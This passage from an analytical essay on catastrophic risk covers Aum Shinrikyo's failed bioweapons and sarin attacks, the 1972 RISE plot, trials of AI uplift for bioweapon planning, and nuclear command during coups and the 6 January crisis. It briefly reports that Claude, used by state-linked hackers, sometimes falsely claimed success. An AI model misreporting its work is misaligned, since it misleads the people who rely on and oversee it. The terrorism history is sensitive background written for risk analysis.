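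In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It burned a gate and hurt nobody. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old Texan and allege that he then threatened OpenAI's headquarters and was carrying a document about the danger of human extinction from AI. His lawyer said he was in a mental health crisis. If the allegations are correct, this is the clearest case so far of violence prompted by fear of extinction from AI, though illness may also have played a part. A few days earlier someone had fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nothing in the note suggested a fear of extinction, and people object to data centres for many local reasons, such as electricity bills.

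These cases are too few to calculate a meaningful rate of violence, and several are unproven. They do suggest that secular visions of the end can attract violent people, as religious and racist ones can. Guy Bartkus, who bombed the clinic in Palm Springs, also had a secular philosophy, although he wanted extinction and people who fear AI want to prevent it.

### Is a warning of extinction an apocalyptic belief?

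Some critics think that research on existential risk is itself a kind of apocalyptic ideology. The best known is Émile Torres, who once worked in the field. Part of the charge is that the field's account of the future follows a familiar apocalyptic pattern, in which humanity faces a final crisis soon, a small group understands it, and survivors will enjoy an almost unlimited future. Torres's own 2016 paper gives some support for this. It notes that, from a transhumanist perspective, a catastrophe that people survive would still deprive them of a kind of paradise, because it would prevent them from reaching a "posthuman" state with abilities beyond natural limits.

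The more serious part concerns what the stakes might excuse. Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth could support 10^16 future lives, then cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would save, on average,

10^16 × 10^(−8) = 10^8,

or 100 million lives. Someone who takes this literally could justify killing a great many people for a reduction in risk too small for anyone to detect. The philosopher Peter Singer, who is sympathetic to much of the movement around these ideas, has also warned that they could supply a rationale for doing almost anything. Critics often cite the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce an international ban on dangerous AI.

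Yudkowsky answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, as they might against an illegal nuclear programme, and that he opposed violence by individuals. State enforcement does differ from individual violence, since a government can publish its rules and give warning, and voters can remove it. But airstrikes on another country can start a war, which is a large risk to take on the basis of a forecast that many experts dispute.

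Defenders of the field say that whether a warning is apocalyptic depends much more on how people hold the belief than on the size of the predicted disaster. Climate scientists also predict catastrophe, but *Dreaming of the end of the world* contrasts their careful gathering of evidence with people's enjoyment of the Mayan prophecy. Unlike a prophet who has received a date from God, a scientist should be able to name the observations that would lower the estimate, and should be pleased to see them. Most organisations that warn of extinction also reject violence, and they usually propose laws, treaties and research. Someone can believe that AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone without the certainty, hatred and acceptance of any means that Althaus and colleagues call fanaticism.

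This answer fits some speakers better than others. The risk from AI can't be estimated from a long series of past extinctions, so the evidence consists of arguments, experiments on existing systems and expert judgement. People can become as attached to an argument as to a revelation. Some advocates speak with near certainty, and some describe the employees of AI companies as murderers, which comes close to dividing humanity into good and evil camps.

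Bostrom's arithmetic also supports violence less than the critics suggest, because it applies to increases in risk as well as reductions. If an attack on a researcher made the public slightly less willing to listen to warnings, or made AI companies more secretive, the arithmetic would count that small harm as millions of lost lives. Killing one engineer would hardly slow an industry that employs many thousands, so an attack seems more likely to increase the risk than to reduce it. The critics' best reply is that this argument against violence depends on a forecast, and a lonely, frightened person who forecasts differently could use the same arithmetic to justify an attack. A flat rule against violence is safer than the calculation because it does not depend on a forecast.

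How the organisation responds when a member abandons that rule is better evidence than its published principles. Stop AI said it reported its co-founder to the police and warned the companies he might attack.

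## Could a small violent group cause a global catastrophe?

No small group has come close to killing ten million people. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with thousands of members, millions of dollars and some trained scientists, probably tried harder than any other. It tried at least ten times to spread bacteria or toxins, apparently without harming anyone, and then killed 22 people in two nerve gas attacks.

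### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo grew out of a yoga studio that Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially sighted acupuncturist, opened in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He renamed himself Shoko Asahara and attracted people who felt that their lives had no purpose. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Asahara's teaching about the apocalypse changed within a few years. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

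The killing began before that last stage. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual exercise, and Asahara, who feared the authorities, had the body secretly burned. Early the next year members killed the dead man's best friend, who had become disillusioned and tried to leave. A few months later they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Each crime made it harder for the people involved to leave.

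In 1990 Aum ran for seats in Japan's parliament, spending millions of dollars and winning only a token number of votes. Bleek thinks this defeat turned the sect from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Aum had already murdered four people by then, though short accounts often say it became violent after losing the election. The defeat seems to have widened its targets from individual enemies to the general public.

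Aum kept growing, from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, with about two dozen properties there and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Some of its projects were absurd. Members visited an archive of Nikola Tesla's papers to read about machines meant to cause earthquakes, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. Its chemical and biological work was more serious. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological side, had done doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

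Most of what we know about that work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary. His team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect, some of them on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned them in much detail about the biological programme, because it had produced no casualties.

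In 1990 members of Aum Shinrikyo drove around the Tokyo area spraying what they believed was a deadly toxin near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the police didn't notice. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed a bacterial mixture from the roof of their own building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell in one day, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*. The day before, members had refused to let officials inspect the building. The police collected samples outside, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack almost two years later.

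The nerve gas worked better. In June 1994, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory that housed three judges hearing a lawsuit involving the sect (Olson, 1999, *Aum Shinrikyo*). Eight people died. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin during the morning rush hour in five subway cars on lines that run through Tokyo's government district.

PSIA's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives the official Japanese count as 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, based on payments to victims. More recent reports, such as *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* in March 2026, give 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. The higher death toll includes a woman who was severely disabled by the gas and died in 2020. Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers in 2018, as ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*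 reports.

Even Aum Shinrikyo mixed apocalyptic aims with ordinary ones. *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism* (Tucker, 1999) lists its objectives as proving a prophecy, eliminating enemies and rivals, halting a court ruling and seizing control of Japan's government. The group chose to attack Matsumoto more because of the court case than because of its apocalyptic beliefs.

### Why the biological programme failed

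Danzig attributed much of the failure to a lack of practical skill. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said at the study's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo had trained on viruses, but the sect was working with bacteria. Danzig's team judged that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge, which people can get only by practice and not from a book, than chemical weapons do.

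Others think the contrast is overstated. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites researchers who hold that all scientific work depends on tacit knowledge, and Collins, who finds it even in the use of bread machines. If they are right, Aum's chemists also needed tacit knowledge and happened to have enough, so the difference between the two programmes would be partly due to luck in who had joined the sect.

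Besides being inexperienced, Aum probably never obtained a dangerous strain of either of the bacteria it worked on. Bleek argues that even if it had, it would probably have failed to grow the strain properly, and then would have infected its own members or dispersed the product too poorly to hurt many other people.

Secrecy made all of this worse. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the attacks and other crimes themselves, and senior people drove the trucks. This kept the plot hidden but left hardly anyone able to spot errors. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. In autumn 1990, the police arrested three leaders for a fraudulent land purchase. The sect concluded that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, which the police knew nothing about.

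Danzig's team called the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", yet occasional police action interrupted the weapons work several times. This suggests that fairly ordinary policing can do a lot of damage to such a programme. But Aum resumed the work after every failure. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, rather than concluding that his scientists lacked the necessary skill.

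Aum is one very strange case, and a more competent group might avoid many of its mistakes. But its two nerve gas attacks would have had to kill about 450,000 times as many people to cause ten million deaths.

The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, the most lethal biological attack listed in Nonproliferation eLearning's *Biological Warfare and Bioterrorism*. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one trained insider did more harm with bacteria than a sect of 10,000 people. This suggests that expertise and access matter more than money or group size in a biological attack.

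Very few terrorists have tried to follow either example. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites a 2022 estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. Most groups seem to prefer weapons they know will work.

### The RISE plot of 1972

RISE meant to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth, a more extreme goal than Aum's, but it had almost none of Aum's resources. It was a small group of students in Chicago, influenced by radical environmentalism and the drug culture of the 1960s. They obtained eight kinds of disease-causing microbes and learned how to grow them. Tucker records that they first meant to attack the whole world and later reduced the target to five states around Chicago.

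The group never attacked anyone. Tucker writes that the plot ended when the cultures were discovered and that the two main plotters fled to Cuba. According to Nonproliferation eLearning, the group was arrested before it could act. Both accounts can be true if the two men fled after their arrest. By some accounts, frightened recruits went to the authorities.

Doctors in 1972 could treat or vaccinate against most of the diseases that RISE had chosen, so even a successful attack would have fallen far short of the group's plan to kill most of humanity. The more practical lesson is that recruitment was risky. The group could hardly have carried out its plan without more people, but anyone it told might have informed on it.

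### Direct and indirect attacks

Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that members of a group trying to kill everyone would need to share that aim. People may join an ordinary terrorist group out of friendship, love or a taste for excitement, but hardly anyone would help to kill everybody for those reasons. The risk of informers is another reason for reassurance.

Aum got around this by hiding its plans from most members. Many ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were for. Asahara needed about a dozen committed people, and the other 10,000 could supply money, buildings and labour in the belief that they were serving a religion. So the argument is strong for a group like RISE, which told its recruits about the plan, and weaker for a large organisation whose leaders can hide it.

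Kallenborn and Ackerman distinguish two ways such a group might attack. In a direct attack, the group uses its own weapon. They think biological weapons are the only existing weapons with which terrorists could even plausibly cause a global catastrophe, because organisms multiply by themselves. It would still be very hard, because diseases have natural limits and governments would respond with quarantines and vaccines.

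Experts disagreed in 2023 about how long these obstacles would last. Some thought the fear was exaggerated, while others thought an engineered threat was almost certain as the tools spread. A National Academies study found that most, if not all, of the technical bottlenecks could be overcome in time. Kallenborn and Ackerman stress "deskilling", in which new tools reduce the training a task requires. They point to an annual competition in which hundreds of student teams do genetic engineering, some of it at a level that only advanced laboratories had reached several years earlier.

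In an indirect attack, the group gets someone else to do the killing. The most likely form is setting off a nuclear war, by interfering with the systems that control the weapons or by staging an attack that one nuclear-armed state blames on another. A stranger possibility is misusing an asteroid deflection system to push an asteroid towards Earth, which would probably take a well-placed insider. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat*, Aum wanted to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had dissolved three years before the group's subway attack.

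Kallenborn and Ackerman rate each route by how much the attackers must want to end the world, how much capability they need, and how far success depends on circumstances outside their control. Direct and indirect attacks both require a strong wish to end the world. A direct attack needs extraordinary capability but depends less on circumstances. An indirect attack also needs a great deal of expertise, and it succeeds only if a government makes the wrong decision at a time of high tension. Spoilers and systemic harm, which work by weakening safeguards, need far less capability but depend heavily on circumstances.

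The two researchers conclude from these ratings that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity any time soon. Ackerman told Stone (2023), in *Assessing The Risks of Existential Terrorism and AI*, that the threat was "not something that I would lose sleep over at the moment." The ratings are preliminary, as the researchers admit, and rest on judgement. Neither the ratings nor the conclusion is expressed as a number.

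Ten million deaths is a much lower threshold than the extinction or collapse that the verdict covers. By most estimates of excess deaths, COVID-19 passed it, although the virus killed only a small percentage of the people it infected. An attacker would therefore not need anything like the uniformly lethal disease that extinction would require. The argument that terrorists can't kill that many people then depends less on the natural limits of disease and more on whether a small group could carry out such an attack at all, which AI could affect.

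### What AI has changed since 2023

Kallenborn and Ackerman expected that AI might lower the barriers considerably. Several developers have since treated this as a real possibility. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice do this. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, backed by about thirty governments, noted that several companies had taken such precautions.

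These were precautions, and a precaution doesn't show that the danger is real. The experiments give a mixed picture:

| Test | With AI | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 2025 trial: average score for a written plan to acquire a biological weapon | 63% (using Claude Opus 4) | 25% (internet only) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025: questions about practical problems in the laboratory | 44% (OpenAI's o3 working alone) | 22% (expert virologists) |
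| Active Site's trial, 2025: novices who completed a series of hands-on laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% (internet only) |

AI helped greatly with writing and answering questions but made no clear difference in laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which Active Site, a research organisation, randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without AI on harmless tasks resembling some of those involved in work with viruses. The result is what one would expect if a lack of tacit knowledge held Aum back and AI could not yet supply that knowledge.

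But the percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other. With so few successes, the trial could not have ruled out a doubling of the success rate. People with AI also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

Small gains could add up, because an attacker has to get through every stage. Take the earlier illustration of a lone attacker with a one in ten chance at each of four stages, and suppose that AI multiplies each chance by the same factor:

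- at 1.4, the overall chance rises about fourfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,600;
- at 2.6, it rises about 46-fold, to about 1 in 220;
- at 0.74, it falls to about 1 in 33,000.

The trial is therefore compatible with AI making almost no difference or a very large one. It also tested models from mid-2025. The models of late 2026 are much more capable, so we cannot infer from the trial how much they would help.

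The evidence on hacking is clearer. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had for the first time completed tasks that usually require a human specialist with more than ten years of experience. Models have improved a great deal since. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about thirty organisations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but it sometimes falsely reported success, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

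AI is better suited to hacking than to biology, because hacking is done entirely on a computer. But hacking is also less likely to cause a global catastrophe. Cyberattacks have killed very few people, and an attack would probably have to disable essential services for a long time or help start a war to kill millions. A small group would need more than an expert hacker to do either, but the indirect attacks that Kallenborn and Ackerman describe are more plausible than they were in 2023.

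For a biological attack, the remaining obstacles are mostly physical. An attacker has to obtain materials, avoid accidents, produce enough of the agent and escape notice. The leading AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and monitor how people use them. These safeguards are weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Some protection therefore has to come from outside AI, such as from companies that check orders for genetic material and public health agencies that can detect an outbreak early.

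The companies' focus on exotic weapons looks right for global catastrophic risk, because no plausible number of car bombs would kill ten million people. Some analysts think they focus on these weapons too much. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) finds "a relative dearth" of similar work on conventional attacks, and notes that bombs have often killed more people than the worst chemical attack by terrorists. This criticism is fair if the aim is to save lives from terrorism in general.

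AI could also weaken the argument about shared aims. Aum's leaders had to find a virologist and a doctor among their followers, and RISE had to confide in recruits. If an AI system can replace an expert accomplice, a lone attacker has fewer people to persuade and fewer who might go to the police. The system could also point out the kind of errors that Aum's scientists hid from Asahara. The trials tested whether AI makes a person more skilled, but none measured whether it lets one person do the work of a group.

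The evidence most likely to overturn the 2023 verdict would come from a larger version of the Active Site trial, with current models and harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps. Suppose that people with no laboratory training, working alone or in twos and threes, completed the whole sequence about half the time with AI and about one time in twenty without it, and that other researchers replicated this with a model anyone can download. It would then be very hard to maintain that the skill required is far beyond a typical terrorist group. Production and dispersal would still be obstacles, and no responsible researcher could test those in full. A smaller improvement might be enough to change the verdict for ten million deaths, as opposed to extinction.

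## Nuclear weapons during violent political crises

A violent struggle for power in a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war if someone stole a weapon or the equipment for ordering its use, if a leader who was losing power ordered a strike, or if a foreign government mistook the turmoil for preparations for war. People often mentioned these risks together after the Capitol attack, but the evidence and remedies differ for each.

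### How a president orders a strike

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, a power called sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the first formal statement of this power to 1948, when the National Security Council left the decision to the "Chief Executive". According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. Officers have to obey it if it is legal.

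If satellites detected missiles heading for the United States, officers would bring the president into an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders. An order would then go through four steps:

1. The president picks from a set of prepared strike options, or asks for a new one if there is time.
2. The president proves his identity to the Pentagon's command centre with a code from a card known as the "biscuit".
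3. The command centre turns the order into a short encrypted message, which includes the codes that unlock the weapons, and sends it to the launch crews. This could take a minute.
4. The crews check the message against codes in their safes and launch. Land-based missiles could leave about two minutes after the order arrives and submarine missiles after about fifteen. Nobody can call them back.

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and it takes only two crews to fire them, so a launch could go ahead even if the other three crews refused.

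The US nuclear launch system is built for speed because missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. But a president can also order a strike when nobody has attacked. Advisers would then have far more time to object, though they still could not overrule the president.

### The vice-president's satchel

A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "emergency satchel" or "nuclear football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds the book of strike options and secure communications equipment. Another aide carries a backup for the vice-president, who would take over if an attack killed or disabled the president.

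Rioters came within 100 feet of Mike Pence and the backup satchel, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon watchdog examining security of nuclear 'football'*. They could not have used it to launch nuclear weapons, because the backup works only if the president is dead or incapacitated, and Trump was alive at the White House. Even the president's own satchel would not have been enough, because the code on the "biscuit", the card the president carries, only confirms the speaker's identity. Knight-Boyle calls it a common misconception that the president carries "the nuclear codes".

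The rioters could have done another kind of serious damage by seizing the communications equipment and the strike plans. Kingston Reif of the Arms Control Association said this would have been a "breach of almost incomprehensible proportions", according to The War Zone's *Security Surrounding Nuclear Football Being Officially Reviewed In Aftermath Of Capitol Siege*. Russia or China might have learned what the United States meant to hit, and planners would have had to draw up new plans. That would have been an intelligence disaster, but far less harmful than a nuclear explosion.

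The danger to the line of succession has received less attention. Pence, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and Senator Chuck Grassley, the first three people in line for the presidency, were all in the Capitol that afternoon. Their deaths would have affected nuclear command only if Trump had died too, but that possibility is a good reason not to gather them in a poorly guarded building.

Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, reportedly did not realise that the satchel had been in danger until it saw security footage at Trump's impeachment trial several weeks later. In a letter published by House Oversight Democrats (2021), Representatives Stephen Lynch and Jim Cooper asked the Pentagon's inspector general to look into four matters:

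- whether anyone had broken security rules on 6 January in a way that endangered the satchel;
- whether the rules for protecting its contents were good enough;
- whether senior officials, above all the head of Strategic Command, would hear about a breach;
- how the Pentagon would respond if an unauthorised person got hold of a satchel.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's 2021 announcement, *Evaluation of the DoD's Notification Procedures for the Presidential Emergency Satchel*, covers only the procedures for alerting officials to a lost, stolen or compromised satchel and for responding afterwards. It does not mention whether anyone broke the rules on 6 January.

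The DoD Office of Inspector General completed its *Evaluation of the DoD Processes and Procedures to Alert DoD Officials* (2022) in October 2022 and released a heavily redacted copy in May 2024. According to its readable headings, the procedures for alerting officials are sufficient, only the president can authorise nuclear use, and nobody can launch weapons with compromised materials. Nearly all the evidence for these findings is redacted, so the public cannot check them. The first finding is also hard to reconcile with the fact that Strategic Command did not know about the near miss for weeks. Perhaps the procedures apply only when a satchel is actually lost.

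### Milley's calls to China

General Mark Milley was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, during the crisis. He testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 28 September 2021 that intelligence had shown the Chinese were worried about an American attack. He therefore called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on 30 October 2020, at the direction of Mark Esper, then defence secretary. They spoke again on 8 January 2021. Milley said he told Li to stay calm because the United States was not going to attack. He also said he was certain that Trump did not intend to attack China.

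The January call took place two days after the Capitol attack, but Milley testified that the Chinese had asked for it on 31 December. Their fear of war therefore came before the riot, although the riot may well have made it worse. In *Peril*, the book that made the calls public, the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa describe Li as badly shaken. No public evidence shows that China raised the alert level of its nuclear forces.

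Woodward and Costa also wrote that Milley had promised to warn Li before any attack. Trump spoke of treason, and Senator Marco Rubio asked Joe Biden to dismiss Milley. Christopher Miller, the acting defence secretary in January 2021, said he had never authorised such a conversation. Some of Trump's opponents were critical too. Alexander Vindman, an army officer who had testified against Trump in his first impeachment, said that if the account was true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and must resign.

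Milley replied that such calls were routine and that he had coordinated both calls with the defence secretary's staff. Eleven people had joined him on the second call, and he had told the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff about it soon afterwards. He and Miller could both be right if their staffs arranged the call without asking Miller himself.

If Milley's sworn account is accurate, he did his job by telling a nuclear-armed rival something true that both countries needed it to believe. A promise to warn the rival of an attack would be much harder to defend, even if he was sure that none was coming, because a general should not offer to reveal his own country's plans. The controversy may also make a future chairman hesitate to call a rival that is misreading an American crisis.

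### Pelosi's call and the limits of the reassurance

Pelosi called Milley later on 8 January. In a letter to House Democrats that day, she said she had asked him how to prevent an "unstable president" from ordering a nuclear strike. Milley testified that he told her only the president can order a launch, but that other people take part in carrying it out. He also told her that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health, and repeatedly assured her that there was no chance of an illegal, unauthorised or accidental launch.

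That assurance did not answer her question. A reckless order from a president would be authorised and deliberate, and it might well be legal.

Milley then called a short meeting with his staff. He testified that its purpose was to review the launch procedures, whereas Woodward and Costa wrote that he told officers not to act on a launch order unless he was involved. In a memo to Congress, cited by the Congressional Research Service, he described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. The chairman normally joins the conference at which officers authenticate a launch order, and makes sure the president is fully informed. Milley was entitled to remind officers of that role, but he was claiming a veto that no law gives him if he told them to wait for his agreement.

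James Schlesinger, Richard Nixon's last defence secretary, later said that in 1974 he had told commanders to check any unusual order from the White House with him first. Many people are glad that he did, but a safeguard that depends on officials quietly exceeding their powers is unreliable.

As a formal safeguard, officers must refuse illegal orders. Under the laws of war, a nuclear strike must be necessary, distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and cause no harm to civilians that is disproportionate to the military aim. The Congressional Research Service expects that, in practice, doubts about legality would lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

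Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, worries about an erratic president during a war, when it is far easier to argue that a strike is legal. He isn't very worried about a president who goes mad in peacetime and orders a strike out of nowhere. If he is right, domestic violence is most dangerous when it coincides with a foreign conflict. There was no such war in January 2021, and no public evidence suggests that Trump considered using nuclear weapons then.

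The historical record is moderately reassuring. In *A Sobering Duty*, Kos studied each president's experience of nuclear command and found that most were horrified by the war plans and tried to avoid using nuclear weapons, though they did not always take their advisers' advice. Very few of those presidents were trying to stay in office after losing an election, so their restraint is weaker evidence of how a president in that position would act.

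### Algiers, 1961

Other nuclear-armed states have been through worse crises. On the night of 21 April 1961, French officers led by four retired generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. France had a nuclear device at its Algerian test site near Reggane, more than 1,000 kilometres to the south.

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais has reconstructed what happened next. One of the rebel leaders, Maurice Challe, reportedly asked the officers at the site not to explode the device and to keep it for the rebels. The officers exploded it on 25 April, on orders from Paris, and the coup collapsed that night. Accounts differ on whether de Gaulle had brought the test forward to keep the device out of rebel hands. The explosion was much smaller than planned, which some people take as a sign that the test was rushed.

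The government never lost control of the device, but that control depended on the loyalty of a few officers in territory where much of the army was wavering. Even so, the rebels were far from being able to use the device, because it was experimental and not a finished weapon. They would have wanted it for bargaining.

### Moscow, 1991

On 18 August 1991, hardliners staging a coup against the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, cut off communications at his holiday house in Crimea, including the link to his nuclear briefcase. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister and one of the plotters, had the second of the country's three nuclear briefcases, and the chief of the General Staff, who answered to Yazov, had the third. The officers in charge of Gorbachev's briefcase soon took it back to Moscow. For about three days, the plotters may therefore have held all the equipment for authorising a launch.

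Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, argued that the General Staff could have launched missiles even without the briefcases. By his account, the commanders of the air force, the navy and the rocket forces agreed among themselves to ignore any launch order from the plotters. Mobile missiles reportedly returned to their bases, where American intelligence could see that they were not preparing to fire.

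Nobody is known to have considered a nuclear launch during the August 1991 Soviet coup. The plotters wanted to save the Soviet Union, which a nuclear war would have destroyed. The coup may have made the world safer in one respect. It alarmed American officials about the security of Soviet weapons, and in September George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev responded with similar cuts.

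### Rostov and Voronezh, 2023

On 24 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin's Wagner mercenaries occupied a Russian military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. The column turned back about 200 kilometres from the capital after Prigozhin made a deal with the government. Vladimir Putin kept control of the nuclear forces throughout, and the United States said it had seen no change in their posture.

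Reuters later reported that some Wagner vehicles had left the main column and headed toward Voronezh-45, a nuclear weapons store. Its reporters could trace them as far as a town about 100 kilometres from the base. Ukraine's head of military intelligence, Kyrylo Budanov, said the fighters had reached the base and wanted to seize small nuclear weapons. Ukraine had an obvious interest in making Russia look unable to guard its arsenal, and the White House said it had no indication that any weapons were at risk. If the fighters had broken in, they would still have needed specialists to assemble and unlock the weapons.

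### Resilience or luck

In all three countries the guards, locks and chains of command mostly worked as designed, and when the formal safeguard failed in 1991, senior officers provided another. It was lucky that those officers held those posts, because if the commander of the rocket forces had sided with the plotters, they would have faced far fewer obstacles to gaining control of the missiles.

Another, less flattering explanation for the good outcomes is that hardly anyone involved had a use for a nuclear explosion, just as most violent people would have no use for Torres's doomsday button. This is mostly good news, but it means that these crises did not really test what would happen if someone in control of the weapons wanted to use them, the situation Pelosi feared.

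Four crises, counting January 2021, are also too few for a useful estimate. If each had the same chance *p* of leading to nuclear use, the chance that none did would be (1 − p)^4. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 53%, so by the usual statistical standard, four crises without nuclear use cannot rule out a one in two chance per crisis. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but it would take about 300 such crises without nuclear use to show by the same standard that the risk is below 1% per crisis. The four cases are therefore little help in choosing the multiplier for the earlier calculation of how much a two-week crisis adds to the risk of nuclear war.

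These crises are more informative about theft. Rebels came closest to a nuclear device in 1961, when one was inside the territory in revolt. Keeping weapons away from likely centres of rebellion, and locking them so that they can't be used without codes held elsewhere, costs little compared with most ways of reducing nuclear risk.

### Proposals to change sole authority

The Capitol attack revived an old debate. On 25 January 2021 Senator Elizabeth Warren and William Perry, a former defence secretary, argued in USA Today that no president should have this power alone, in an article that *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* cites. In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority. Knight-Boyle reviews the main proposals and the objections to them:

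| Proposal | What it would do | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act (Markey and Lieu, 2025) | Congress would have to approve a nuclear first strike | Hard to apply once the country is at war, and may conflict with the president's powers as commander-in-chief |
| Nuclear First Strike Security Act (Peters, 2025) | The defence secretary would certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal | Gives an unelected official a veto |
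| Betts and Waxman (2017) | The defence secretary would certify that an order is valid and the attorney general that it is legal, except under enemy attack | Officials could disagree about whether an attack is under way |
| Perry and Collina | Take land-based missiles off alert and stop planning to launch on warning | Both sides might race to put missiles back on alert in a crisis |
| Feaver | Build missile defences so that the president need not hurry | Rivals would build more missiles |

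Other bills would adopt a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A milder bill, introduced by Representative Elissa Slotkin in September 2022, would have required the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. It did not advance past committee, according to ProPublica's *H.R.8902* (2022).

Only the proposals that limit a first strike address what Pelosi feared. Taking missiles off alert would instead help against a false alarm. None of the five proposals would do much to stop a rival from misreading a crisis. Regular contact between the two militaries seems more useful for that.

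Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available system as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only abolishing them would remove its risks. This seems too pessimistic about requiring a second official to approve a launch. One of her objections is that the second official might be dead or out of reach when missiles are on their way, but Betts and Waxman make an exception for that case.

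The better objection is that the president chooses the people who would sign. In January 2021, the secretary of defense and the attorney general were both acting officials. Miller had run the Pentagon for only two months, since Trump fired Esper. Jeffrey Rosen had been acting attorney general for two weeks, yet he refused to support Trump's claims of election fraud, and he kept his job after senior colleagues threatened to resign if Trump replaced him. A president's own appointees can therefore act as a check, though relying on them would be unwise.

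The debate has since moved from domestic turmoil to war, where Weaver thought the safeguards were weakest. During the war with Iran, Slovic and McDermott (2026) argued in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that Trump showed many of the psychological traits that could lead a president to use nuclear weapons unwisely. Diagnosis from a distance is unreliable, and a rule that binds every president would not require a diagnosis. In October more than 200 organisations asked Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (2026). Congress has passed none of the bills to limit sole authority, and those still pending will lapse when its term ends in January 2027.

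## Does political violence grow into war or state breakdown?

Political violence kills few people in the United States. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, counted 79 murders in politically motivated terrorist attacks from the start of 2020 to 10 September 2025, or 0.07% of all murders. Such violence would have to escalate to end in a global catastrophe. An assassination might set off a war, a failed putsch might prepare the way for a later seizure of power, or polarisation might lead to civil war.

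### How much violence there is

Most counts rose in 2025, but they differ greatly in size. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) lists 39 attacks and 35 foiled plots, 27% more than in 2024, and 50 deaths. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recorded 40 attacks and 31 deaths, according to WaterISAC (2026). The Anti-Defamation League, which tracks extremism, counted 20 killings in 2023 and 13 in 2024. Early in 2025 it had already counted 15, but 14 of them came from one attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day (ADL, 2025).

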